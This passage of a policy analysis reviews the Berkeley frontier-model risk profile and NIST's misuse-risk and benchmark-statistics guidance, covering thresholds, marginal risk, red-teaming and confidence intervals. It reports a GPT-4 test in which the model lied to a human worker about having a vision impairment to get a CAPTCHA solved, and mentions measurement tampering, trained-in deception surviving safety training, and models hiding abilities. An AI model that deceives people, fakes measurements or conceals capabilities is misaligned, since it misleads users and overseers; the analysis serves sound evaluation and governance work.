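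The profile also doesn't stop a developer from moving its limit after a bad result. Under Manage 1.2, it repeats a Playbook suggestion that organizations review their tolerances and "re-calibrate, as needed" in light of monitoring and assessment. A company could describe raising its limit as recalibration. The profile therefore improves on NIST's treatment of thresholds mainly by describing unacceptable outcomes, and it lets the developer set the limit.

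### Red-teaming and other tests

The profile does more to supply the missing methods. For frontier models, it recommends that red teams look for the severe harms identified under the Map function, including help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and self-replication. They should also look for societal risks such as discrimination. Several developers had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test for these risks before release.

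The group also describes how to organize the work:

1. Red teams test an early version of the model, before the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further to adjust its behaviour). They then test the final version, because fine-tuning can introduce new abilities or weaknesses.
2. They get enough access for the depth of evaluation required.
3. If the developer plans to publish the weights, they check whether its safeguards survive further fine-tuning by someone who has downloaded the model.
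4. Teams separate from the model's developers take part, with independent organizations "as appropriate".

The third step matters because a refusal learned in training is of little use if someone who downloads the model can cheaply train it away. The group also suggests using a language model to write test cases, as DeepMind did to test an earlier model, Gopher, and offering outside researchers rewards and legal protection for finding problems.

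The profile includes a recommendation from Anthropic that experts on the subject and on language models together spend at least 100 hours probing a model in each area. That is about two and a half weeks of work for one person, which is not much time to assess something like whether a model could help build a weapon, though it would rule out testing for only an afternoon.

The group also suggests that developers compare their testing effort with the effort behind published tests, including the tests for emergent abilities that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, which helped run the GPT-4 tests, thought more testing was necessary, so a developer could follow this suggestion by matching them and still fall short of the center's standard.

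A test of GPT-4 shows what red-teaming can establish. Testers gave a pre-release version of the model the goal of gaining power and told it to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, though nobody had told it to lie. One such success is enough to show that a model can deceive someone, but the testers would have learned much less from a failed attempt.

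The group lists dozens of public benchmarks, including WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons. It also lists tests of school mathematics and general knowledge that frontier models mastered long ago, but it tells developers to replace obsolete tests with current equivalents. The group wanted its guidance to remain usable for ten years, which is probably a reason it describes kinds of tests instead of setting fixed scores.

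A developer that follows all this will know much better what to test than one that uses only NIST's Core. The two developers in the example could still choose one attempt or ten for each task. Under the profile, developers should consider the tools that customers might add, which makes a single attempt with basic tools harder to defend, but there is no set minimum.

### How much evidence the profile requires

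The group's advice on publishing weights is the closest it comes to a rule on evidence. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't shut down the copies, so the group wants developers of frontier models to offer restricted access first, for example through their own servers. It advises publishing the weights only after there is a "sufficient level of confidence in risk management" and no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. The group expects this confidence to be especially hard to reach for the most capable models.

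This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so weak evidence becomes a reason to wait. That improves on NIST's Measure 1.1, but the rule applies only to publishing weights, and the developer decides for itself when it is confident enough.

The profile adds less to NIST's subcategories on validity (Measure 2.5) and on whether the tests themselves work (Measure 2.13), where one would look for a standard of evidence. For these, it mostly repeats suggestions from the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile, such as estimating and documenting the statistical variance of a metric. As with NIST's own guidance, the developer can report a wide confidence interval and still release the model.

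Estimating risk from test results is also optional. Under Map 5.1, the Berkeley profile suggests that developers *consider* estimating harm in numbers, such as potential deaths, after rating it on a simpler scale. It argues that even imperfect estimates can show that one scenario is orders of magnitude worse than another. That would help a developer decide what to work on first. To satisfy Measure 2.6, the developer also needs a probability and an argument that safeguards bring the remaining risk below its limit.

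The group gives some of the reasons for these gaps. It postponed guidance on detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to fake a good result, because the best detection method it knew of wasn't robust. It also cites experiments in which Anthropic's researchers trained deceptive behaviour into models and then failed to remove it with standard safety training. Repeating the same test won't show whether a model is hiding an ability, and requiring a narrower confidence interval could even give false reassurance. Still, the group could have asked developers to try their tests on a model with a known hidden ability.

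### Trials and uptake

The Berkeley group tested a draft of its guidance by applying it to existing foundation models. For version 1.1, it used newer models and moved the trials into a separate document. These trials can show whether an instruction is clear enough to apply, and where a developer has published too little for an outsider to judge. They can't show that the profile would have changed a release decision, because the developer had already made it.

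The profile includes an example of how hard it can be for outsiders to check whether a developer followed its guidance. xAI gave users restricted access to Grok-1 before publishing the weights, which fits the recommended order. But the group writes that it doesn't know what safety testing xAI did in between, so it can't tell whether the company followed the substance of the advice.

A resemblance between the profile and what developers do is poor evidence that they use it, because many of its recommendations came from existing practice. These include OpenAI's early lists of possible misuses and Anthropic's policy of testing models as they grow. Model developers also commented on drafts. This makes the guidance more realistic, but a company could comply with much of it without having read it.

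### Whether an academic profile carries any weight

The Berkeley profile comes from a university research center that has no power over frontier developers, and a company that ignores it faces no consequences. But the AI RMF is voluntary too, and NIST leaves others free to write profiles. A frontier developer has no more legal duty to follow Measure 2.6 than to follow Berkeley's guidance on it.

That reply answers the objection that the group overstepped, but the two documents still aren't equal in practice. Colorado's original AI Act recognized NIST's framework in the legal defence it offered companies. NIST's openness also means that a developer that finds Berkeley's guidance too strict can write its own profile, with a looser definition of unacceptable risk, and still say that it follows the AI RMF.

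The Berkeley team doesn't think voluntary guidance is enough either. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, it called for mandatory standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. It describes the profile as "soft law" that regulators could draw on when writing binding rules, and has published a document mapping its guidance to the EU's AI Act and other standards.

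This seems the most plausible way for the profile to gain authority, and parts of it are ready for that. A regulator could check whether a developer had tested both an early and a final version of its model, or had given outside testers access. The guidance on unacceptable risk would be harder to enforce, because before ordering a company to stop, the regulator would have to decide what probability is "substantial" and which mitigations are adequate. The Berkeley group has left both questions open.

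## The AI Safety Institute's misuse-risk guidance

While the Berkeley group was revising its profile, NIST's AI Safety Institute was working on the risk that people will deliberately use the same models to harm public safety. It produced two drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, one in 2024 and one in 2025, both numbered AI 800-1.

The guidance originated with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to set guidelines that would enable developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", to red-team their models. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that is useful in many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model meets this definition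 even if it has safeguards to prevent users from exploiting those abilities.

That definition fits frontier models but may also fit many others. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, GovAI's comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that at least 180 released models met the definition's size and training criteria. They thought few of these, if any, posed serious risks. They suggested that NIST name some clear cases, such as any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

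NIST released the first draft on July 26, 2024, with comments due by September 9, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The second draft followed on January 15, 2025. Five days later, President Trump rescinded the executive order. The guidance did not depend on the order alone, because NIST had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, the statute behind the AI RMF. The institute went on taking comments until March 15. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have finalized, withdrawn or replaced the document, so the voluntary second draft appears to be the latest version.

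### Threat profiles and forecasts

The guidance has seven objectives for developers: to identify potential misuse, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they did. For each objective, NIST suggests practices and the records that would show whether a developer had followed them. A developer may use other practices if it explains why they work at least as well.

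Work on the first objective begins before training, when the developer forecasts the planned model's capabilities from evidence about proxy models, which are similar models already in use. The developer might look at how well its previous model wrote malicious code, how often criminals tried to use that model and whether the safeguards held. It also records how the new model will differ from the proxies and how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast can't rule out a need for stronger safeguards, NIST suggests testing more often during training.

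The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told NIST that predicting and measuring capabilities is highly uncertain and often inconclusive. NIST concedes much of this, writing that the amount of data and computation used in training has an uncertain relationship to what a model can do. The difficulty is greatest at the frontier, where every available proxy model may be weaker than the planned one.

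The developer then writes threat profiles that each identify an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. One profile might cover ransomware groups, criminals who lock a victim's data and demand payment. They have to choose a victim, break in, spread through the network and collect the money. A model may help a lot with some of these tasks and very little with others.

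In its appendix on cyberattacks, NIST distinguishes three ways a model could help such groups. Automation lets a group attempt more attacks with the same staff. Attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Accessibility lets people carry out attacks they previously lacked the skill for.

### Marginal risk

For each threat profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of harm. NIST is concerned with marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with existing models, software and other resources.

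NIST illustrates this with a model that automates a task taking up 20% of an attacker's working time. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If ransomware groups were doing $1 billion of damage a year (an invented figure), the total would rise to $1.25 billion, and the marginal risk would be $250 million a year.

Now suppose the groups already have a tool that saves them 15% of the time the work would take by hand, and they replace it with the new model, which saves 20%. The number of attacks is multiplied by 0.85 ÷ 0.80, an increase of about 6%, and the marginal risk is only about $62 million. The model is just as capable as before, but it adds less risk because the attackers already had a tool that saved them time.

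NIST warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Extra attacks may bring in less because criminals have already hit the easiest victims, or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. Effects can also compound. If a model lets each group attempt 25% more attacks, raises the success rate from 4% to 5% (a 25% increase) and brings in 10% more groups, the damage grows by about 72%, more than the 60% from adding the three increases.

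For a rare and very destructive attack, NIST suggests multiplying its impact by the increase in likelihood. A model that raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 1.2% would add $20 million a year in expected damage.

Marginal risk is the right quantity for deciding whether one release makes things worse. But the baseline includes existing models, so the baseline rises with each release. Suppose ten successive models each cut the time per attack by 5%, and attackers spend the same total time. Each release adds only about 5% to the number of attacks, which every developer might consider tolerable, but after ten releases there are 67% more attacks than at the start. NIST tells developers to update their estimates as the world changes, but it doesn't suggest a limit on the accumulated risk. Only a regulator, or developers acting together, could set that limit.

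### Planning and security

Under the second objective, the developer decides which safeguards each expected capability would require and what it will do if those safeguards are inadequate. It considers the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect legal obligations. NIST does not suggest a level of tolerance. The company in the ransomware example would have to decide how much of the extra $250 million it could accept.

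The third objective covers theft and other unauthorized access. A filter on a company's website can't stop someone who has copied the model's weights, so NIST advises developers not to build a model that depends on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of a breach. If that risk grows, they should adjust or halt development until they control it. This advice can stop a project before any decision about deployment, but the developer judges how much risk reduction is sufficient.

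### Measuring what the model can do

The fourth objective is the most useful part of the guidance for someone designing tests. NIST recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more precise and expensive ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. It classifies tests by how closely they resemble the misuse:

- **Close match.** The model tries to break into a real computer system, with the owner's permission.
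- **Safe proxy.** The model helps with a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one.
- **Subtask.** The model attempts one difficult step in the chain.
- **Similar capabilities.** The model attempts a task that experts think draws on similar skills, such as a puzzle from a hacking competition.
- **Simpler task.** The model looks for security flaws in short snippets of code, which is much easier than finding them in real software.

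An easy test is reassuring only when the model fails it. If a model can't find a flaw in twenty lines of code, it probably can't find one in an operating system, but a model that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. Frontier models pass most easy tests, so their developers soon have to use the expensive ones. NIST writes in its appendix on chemical and biological risks that simple tests often have limited value because the best models already match human experts on them.

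Comparison with a proxy model has the same weakness. In NIST's example, earlier laboratory studies have measured how much model A helps people with a biological task. If model B does much worse than model A on related questions, model B's developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. A small company can then avoid running its own laboratory study, but the comparison can't show that the risk is manageable for a model that does better than every earlier one.

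NIST also gives the advice on elicitation that is missing from the AI RMF. Evaluators should "maximize model performance" by adjusting prompts, connecting the model to suitable software or training it further. For hacking tests, they can try different setups on practice tasks that are kept separate from the real test tasks. They can also read records of failed attempts to see which tools the model looked for, and install them. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the gap when interpreting the score. They can also estimate how much users will improve the model's performance after release.

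This would have helped with the earlier example of two developers who tested the same model on 100 hacking tasks. The developer that allowed one attempt with basic tools didn't maximize performance. NIST mentions repeated trials as a way to improve results, especially when the attacker can check whether an attempt worked, but it doesn't specify how many to run. The developer should also record its methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the test, so an outsider who saw the records could tell that the score was low because the model had only one attempt at each task.

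### Testing the safeguards

A capability test shows what a model can do when no safeguards restrict it. NIST suggests a separate exercise in which a red team tries to get past the safeguards and reach a goal set in advance, with incentives to try hard and a way to score its success. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.

The red team will usually have less time than real criminals. A developer can compensate by giving the team more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into parts. Any proxy task should be no harder than the real crime, because otherwise a failure might only mean the task was too difficult. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society (2024) had asked for subject experts and realistic settings in these exercises.

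In the ransomware example, suppose the red-team results suggest that the safeguards would keep 60% of the groups from using the model. If all groups do equal damage and the blocked ones don't switch to another new model, the remaining marginal risk is 40% of $250 million, or $100 million a year. If the safeguards actually stop only 40% of the groups, the remaining risk is $150 million a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the percentage of groups blocked, and NIST acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions.

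The types of safeguards available don't seem to have changed much since the drafts. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers filtering training data, later training to make models refuse, monitoring, and controlling access. NIST listed all four in its second draft.

### Deciding whether to deploy

Under the fifth objective, the developer puts safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk and chooses how to deploy the model. It should have evidence that the safeguards work before relying on them. If it can't manage the risk adequately, it decides whether to modify or delay the deployment, for instance by releasing the model to a limited group first or gathering more evidence. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, NIST suggests giving verified defenders early access so that they can fix some flaws before attackers find them.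 However, it warns that many organizations are slow to install fixes.

NIST also suggests considering a margin of safety, larger for risks that are "more severe or less certain". The Berkeley profile has a similar margin, but NIST ties its size to both the stakes and the uncertainty. This comes close to a rule on evidence that the AI RMF lacks, which is that a developer should need more confidence when the possible harm is worse. For example, a developer that estimates its residual risk at $100 million might treat it as $130 million because attackers will probably learn new ways around the safeguards. NIST gives no formula for the margin's size.

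Finally, the developer records why it considers the residual risk within its tolerance. One company may tolerate an extra $50 million a year in ransomware damage, and another $150 million. Without a margin, the first would have to hold the model back or improve its safeguards, while the second could release it, even if both had followed every earlier practice and agreed on every measurement.

Developers also set the limit on acceptable risk from biological weapons. In the chemical and biological appendix, NIST writes that organizations typically combine safeguards to reach "risk levels acceptable to the organization". This is odd because NIST says in the same appendix that the government has information about dangerous groups and past incidents that companies lack. Developers can consult the government about threats, but NIST doesn't give it a say in the limit.

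### After release

The last two objectives cover monitoring and disclosure. NIST advises developers to look for misuse, prepare responses, protect outside researchers who report problems in good faith, and pay rewards for finding flaws. It also recommends publishing regular reports on their tests and safeguards, leaving out details that would help attackers. Developers can then use evidence from real use to correct their estimates for the next model. If ransomware attacks rose by 40% when a developer had predicted 10%, it would have reason to check its assumptions, although other causes could explain the rise.

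Monitoring is harder when models act on their own. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that the text an AI agent produces may not reveal misuse, so developers should also monitor its effects on its surroundings. They added that when several agents interact, monitoring only one may not be enough. The Center for Data Innovation likewise warned in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that misuse can cascade through networks of agents. NIST discusses agents in its section on hacking tests but didn't add specific advice on monitoring them to the sixth objective.

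### What changed in the second draft

NIST received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main additions: an appendix on measuring misuse risk, appendices on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks, more emphasis on marginal risk, changes for open models, and advice for other companies in the supply chain. The two appendices on specific risks take up nearly half of the document, excluding endnotes.

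NIST also changed the wording of several practices, as the table shows.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk, and define a risk threshold for each threat profile. | Match expected capabilities to safeguards, and consider the organization's risk tolerances. |
| Elicitation | Test systems that are "reasonably optimized" for the task. | "Maximize model performance" on the task. |
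| Red teams | Rely on external experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer. | Consider independence as one factor among several. |
| Margin of safety | Leave a margin between the estimated risk and the organization's tolerance. | Leave a margin between the estimated risk and the expected real-world risk. |
| Unmanaged risk | Modify, delay or cancel the deployment. | Modify or delay the deployment. |

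In its second draft, NIST made the advice on testing more demanding but loosened the advice on limits. Under the first draft, a developer would have written down a threshold for ransomware before measuring anything, though it could have chosen the number itself and revised it later. Under the second, it can wait until the deployment decision to show that the risk is within its tolerance. This makes it easier to choose a tolerance after seeing the result, which GovAI's researchers had warned NIST against.

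The new text reflected requests from several groups. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its comments on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had asked NIST to arrange the objectives by stages of a model's life. NIST kept the objectives in the same order but added a diagram showing the stage at which each one falls.

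METR had asked for more guidance on elicitation and on robust safeguards, according to PulseAugur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*. The second draft largely meets the first request, whether or not METR's comment was the reason. On safeguards, NIST added that red teams should have a performance metric and that developers should consider testing the model both with and without its protections. NIST still didn't say what result would make a safeguard robust enough. This gap is more serious than any that remains in elicitation, because developers of highly capable models can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous skill and increasingly have to argue that their safeguards work.

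### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In the first draft, NIST advised developers to compare estimated risk with a risk threshold before deploying a model. Schuett and colleagues objected that the estimates were too unreliable to determine whether to deploy. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which developers can check more reliably, and otherwise as one input to a broader judgment. This was a change of emphasis for two of them, Schuett and Anderljung, who earlier in 2024 had asked NIST to have developers compare risk estimates with preset limits.

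The ransomware example shows how the conversion could work. Suppose a developer won't accept more than $100 million of added damage a year, which is 10% of the baseline. If a model automates a share *x* of each group's work, the number of attacks grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). This factor stays at or below 1.10 only if *x* is no more than about 9%. The developer could therefore set a capability threshold at 9% of the work and deploy a model below it without special safeguards. A model that automates 20% would need safeguards that keep out at least 60% of the groups.

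The 9% limit is easier to test, but it depends on the same rough assumptions as the damage estimate. If cheap attacks attract many new criminals, the limit should be lower than 9%. Capability thresholds therefore still rely on an unreliable estimate, but the developer makes it earlier, before knowing the result and while outsiders have time to criticize the reasoning.

MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for quantitative risk thresholds that third parties review. MIRI also wanted red lines, which Schuett and colleagues define as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. GovAI's researchers also want developers to use both risk and capability thresholds, so the two groups disagree less than it may seem. A developer could publish its risk threshold and the calculation behind its capability threshold, have outsiders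 review both, and then base its decisions on the capability test. That seems better than using either threshold alone.

In the second draft, NIST suggests matching capabilities to safeguards, which resembles part of GovAI's proposal. But NIST doesn't recommend setting the test score that triggers a safeguard. It also removed the practice of defining risk thresholds and didn't replace it with capability thresholds. GovAI's researchers had called that practice appropriate, although they objected to how developers would use risk thresholds.

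Schuett and colleagues also proposed that developers of the most capable models write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. For ransomware, the developer would connect the capability score, the red-team result and the estimate of remaining damage, and explain why each step follows. NIST asks for many of these pieces in its documentation lists. A safety case would make a missing step easier to notice, such as an unstated assumption that blocked criminals won't switch to another model.

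### Practices beyond current science

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, asked NIST to provide technical guidance for each practice and to label a practice "aspirational" if none exists. It worried that legislators would turn voluntary advice into legal duties that nobody knew how to fulfil, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of lawmakers relying on NIST. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) agreed that the science of measuring frontier AI safety was still immature.

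NIST called all seven objectives "aspirational" in the first draft. In the second, it called them "target" outcomes and added in a footnote that some may be difficult to achieve fully with current science. It also told developers to take into account that measurement methods are immature.

The labelling SIIA requested is reasonable. A legislator should know that counting successful hacking attempts is a more mature practice than estimating how many criminals a safeguard will deter. But the labels could do harm if companies took them as permission to skip the less mature practices. A severe risk that nobody can measure well is a reason for a larger margin of safety or a more limited release. NIST could have labelled the weak methods and said what developers should do until better ones exist.

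SIIA also argued that people would expect "managing" misuse risk to mean reducing the possibility of harm to zero. Neither draft requires this, since a developer can set a tolerance above zero. The worry is more plausible in court, where a company might have to defend its written tolerance after someone used its model in an attack. This legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their tolerances vague, and it is an argument for having regulators set them.

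### Open models

The sharpest practical disagreement was over models whose weights anyone can download. SIIA thought the fifth objective would be extremely difficult for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for one that releases open models. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that open models benefit research and outside oversight, but recommended that developers assess highly capable models more extensively before publishing their weights, and not publish the weights of models more capable than all existing ones.

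In the ransomware example, the safeguards kept out 60% of the groups. If the developer publishes the weights, the groups can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them, and may be able to train away its refusals. The marginal risk could then return to nearly the full $250 million. A developer with a tolerance of $150 million could therefore offer the model through its own servers but not publish the weights. SIIA is right that the same rule is harder for open developers to meet, but that doesn't make it unfair, because publishing the weights does create more risk.

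Considering marginal risk also favours many open models. If criminals can already download a model that automates 20% of their work, a new one with the same ability adds little risk. In the second draft, NIST emphasized this comparison and made the guidance more proportionate for open developers. Like the Berkeley group, it advised developers to consider offering a model through their own servers before publishing the weights. This is a sensible compromise for models behind the frontier. The comparison doesn't help with an open model that would be the most capable in the world, so the decision again depends on the developer's risk tolerance.

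### Specialized biology models

The definition in the executive order excludes most AI models built for biology, such as tools for designing proteins, because they are too small or too narrow. Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to say that at least parts of the guidance might apply to these models. In the second draft, NIST acknowledged that these models are an important potential source of risk but left them out, noting that their capabilities typically need to be measured in other ways.

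Separate tests make sense because a protein-design tool doesn't answer a novice's questions, so a test of laboratory advice would reveal little about it. But threat profiles, security, staged release and incident reporting don't depend on a model's size, and NIST could have recommended them for both kinds of model.

The exclusion also leaves a difficulty for frontier developers. NIST lists operating specialized biological tools, and helping people use them, among the capabilities a general model might have. Such a model could let people with much less training use a tool built for experts. Its developer can test the model with the tools available before release, but someone else may publish a stronger tool a month later.

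## NIST's guidance on benchmark tests and their statistics

In its misuse guidance, NIST told developers to get the best performance they could out of a model, but it didn't say how many questions or runs they need before they can trust a score. Two NIST publications from early 2026 deal with that narrower problem. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to running benchmark tests, and NIST AI 800-3 is a report on how to analyse the results. NIST's testing centre was still called CAISI when both came out.

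A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. In an automated benchmark, a program or another AI model marks the answers, so the test is easy to repeat and to run on many models. Developers and governments often use such tests, but CAISI has complained that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid.

### The draft guide

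CAISI released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The practices are for technical staff at companies that build or deploy AI and at outside evaluators. By early December, NIST had not listed a final version among the centre's news, so the January draft is probably still current.

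The draft covers automated tests of language models and AI agents. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), CAISI thinks these tests work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when the task is subjective or involves a person. Trials with human participants therefore need separate guidance. CAISI also acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests.

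The work has three stages. In the first, the evaluator writes down how people will use the results and what capability the test should measure. The evaluator then chooses benchmarks and records whether each one measures that capability directly or is only a proxy.

The choice of benchmark can change which model appears to be the better hacker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for two American models on two hacking benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available points and GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%.

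The evaluator also has to consider contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, and Defense One (2026) reported that NIST now has a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data.

In the second stage, the evaluator designs the procedure and runs the test. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four design principles as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt and budget makes the comparison fair, but a model that needs a different prompt may look weaker than it is. In tests for misuse risk, evaluators should usually prioritize performance optimization.

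CAISI treats internet access as an especially important setting because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. The draft also covers tracking results and searching for bugs. It treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which leaves the choice to the evaluator.

The third stage is analysis and reporting. Evaluators should give a standard error or confidence interval with each score, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total, and limit their claims to what they tested. If a model solved 31 of 100 puzzles, the developer should report that, along with the tools and budget, and shouldn't conclude that the model "can't hack". CAISI also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did in a test, as an emerging practice.

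CAISI warns in the draft that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. Their effect can be larger than the error the analysis covers. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower, while the standard errors CAISI reported there for GLM-5.2 were about one point.

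### Two kinds of accuracy

A score of 80% on a science benchmark describes how well the model did on those particular questions, and it also estimates how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included "generalized accuracy."

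Safety decisions nearly always depend on generalized accuracy, because people who misuse a model are unlikely to ask it the exact questions on a public test. But the wider set of questions can be hard to define. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its developers kept only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A score on it generalizes, at best, to other questions that would pass the same filter. Those questions may have little to do with making a weapon. This is a matter of construct validity, which a confidence interval doesn't measure.

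### A score of 83% and a limit of 80%

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold of 80% on a 198-question test, and its model scores 83% on one run. Is the model over the threshold?

If the developer treats the questions as a random sample from a wider set, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For a score of 80% on 198 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 5.6 points. For a score of 83%, the margin is slightly smaller, and the interval runs from about 78% to 88%. This interval includes the 80% limit, so the developer can't conclude from the score that the model is above it.

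It can't show that the model is below the limit either. On this test, any result from 147 to 168 correct answers, or about 74% to 85%, is consistent with the model being either above or below the limit at 95% confidence. A developer that holds a model back only when the test shows it is over the limit could release one that scored 84%. If the developer had to show that the model was under the limit, the model would need to score below about 74%. Statistics can't determine who should bear the burden of proof, but for a severe risk it seems right to put it on the developer, as Saparning's scheme would. To reduce the margin of error to 3 points at a score of 83%, the developer would need about 600 questions.

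Asking each question several times reduces only part of the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. Results vary between questions because some are harder for a model than others, and they vary between runs of the same question because a model can answer correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If *b* is the variance between questions and *w* is the variance between runs of the same question, then with *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is (*b* + *w* ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*. For benchmark accuracy, it is only *w* ÷ (*nK*), because the questions are fixed.

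At a score of 80%, *b* and *w* add up to 0.16. If *b* is 0.12 and *w* is 0.04 (an invented split), the 95% margins on 198 questions are as follows.

| What the score is meant to describe | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| These 198 questions | ±2.8 points | ±0.9 points |
| All similar questions | ±5.6 points | ±4.9 points |

More runs soon make the score on the fixed test very precise. For the wider set, the margin stays above 4.8 points no matter how many runs the developer does, and only adding questions would bring it lower. If the model averaged 83% over ten runs, the developer could be confident that its accuracy was above 80% on these questions, but not that it was above 80% on similar ones.

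The developer's decision may then depend on how it worded the limit. If the limit is "80% on this test", the model exceeds it, but if the limit is "80% on graduate-level science questions", the result is inconclusive. A developer that followed the first stage of the draft guide would have settled this before running the test.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend a way to get more information from the same answers, called a generalized linear mixed model. Statisticians in other fields have long used such models, but few AI evaluators do. A simple textbook version looks like this:

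log(*p*<sub>ij</sub> ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>ij</sub>)) = *θ*<sub>i</sub> − *d*<sub>j</sub>, where *d*<sub>j</sub> ~ Normal(0, *σ*²)

- *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly on one attempt. The left side of the equation is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.
- *θ*<sub>i</sub> (theta) is the ability of model *i*. It is a "fixed effect", a separate number that the analyst estimates for each model.
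- *d*<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of question *j*. It is a "random effect", which means that the analyst treats the questions as draws from a wider set.
- *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of difficulty in that wider set. The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution", here a normal distribution with an average of zero.

The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects, and "generalized" because it uses the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

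For a model with an ability of 2, the chance of a correct answer is 88% on a question of average difficulty, 50% on a question with a difficulty of 2, and 12% on one with a difficulty of 4. Benchmark accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is their average over the whole distribution of difficulty. If *σ* is 2, this model's generalized accuracy is about 78%. This is lower than the 88% for an average question because hard questions reduce the average by more than easy ones can raise it.

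The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. One assumption in this simple version is that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. This would fail if one developer's training data included some of the answers, because those questions would then be easy for its model. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and those checks can also reveal faults in the benchmark.

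### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on benchmark results from 22 frontier models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test of knowledge in several languages).

NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. Evaluators often take the average score and calculate its standard error from the number of questions, as in the 83% example. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but the interval is much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for variation in the choice of questions, which are fixed. More runs per question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed them further, with similar accuracy estimates.

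Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival's on GPQA-Diamond without having shown that the model was better at that kind of question.

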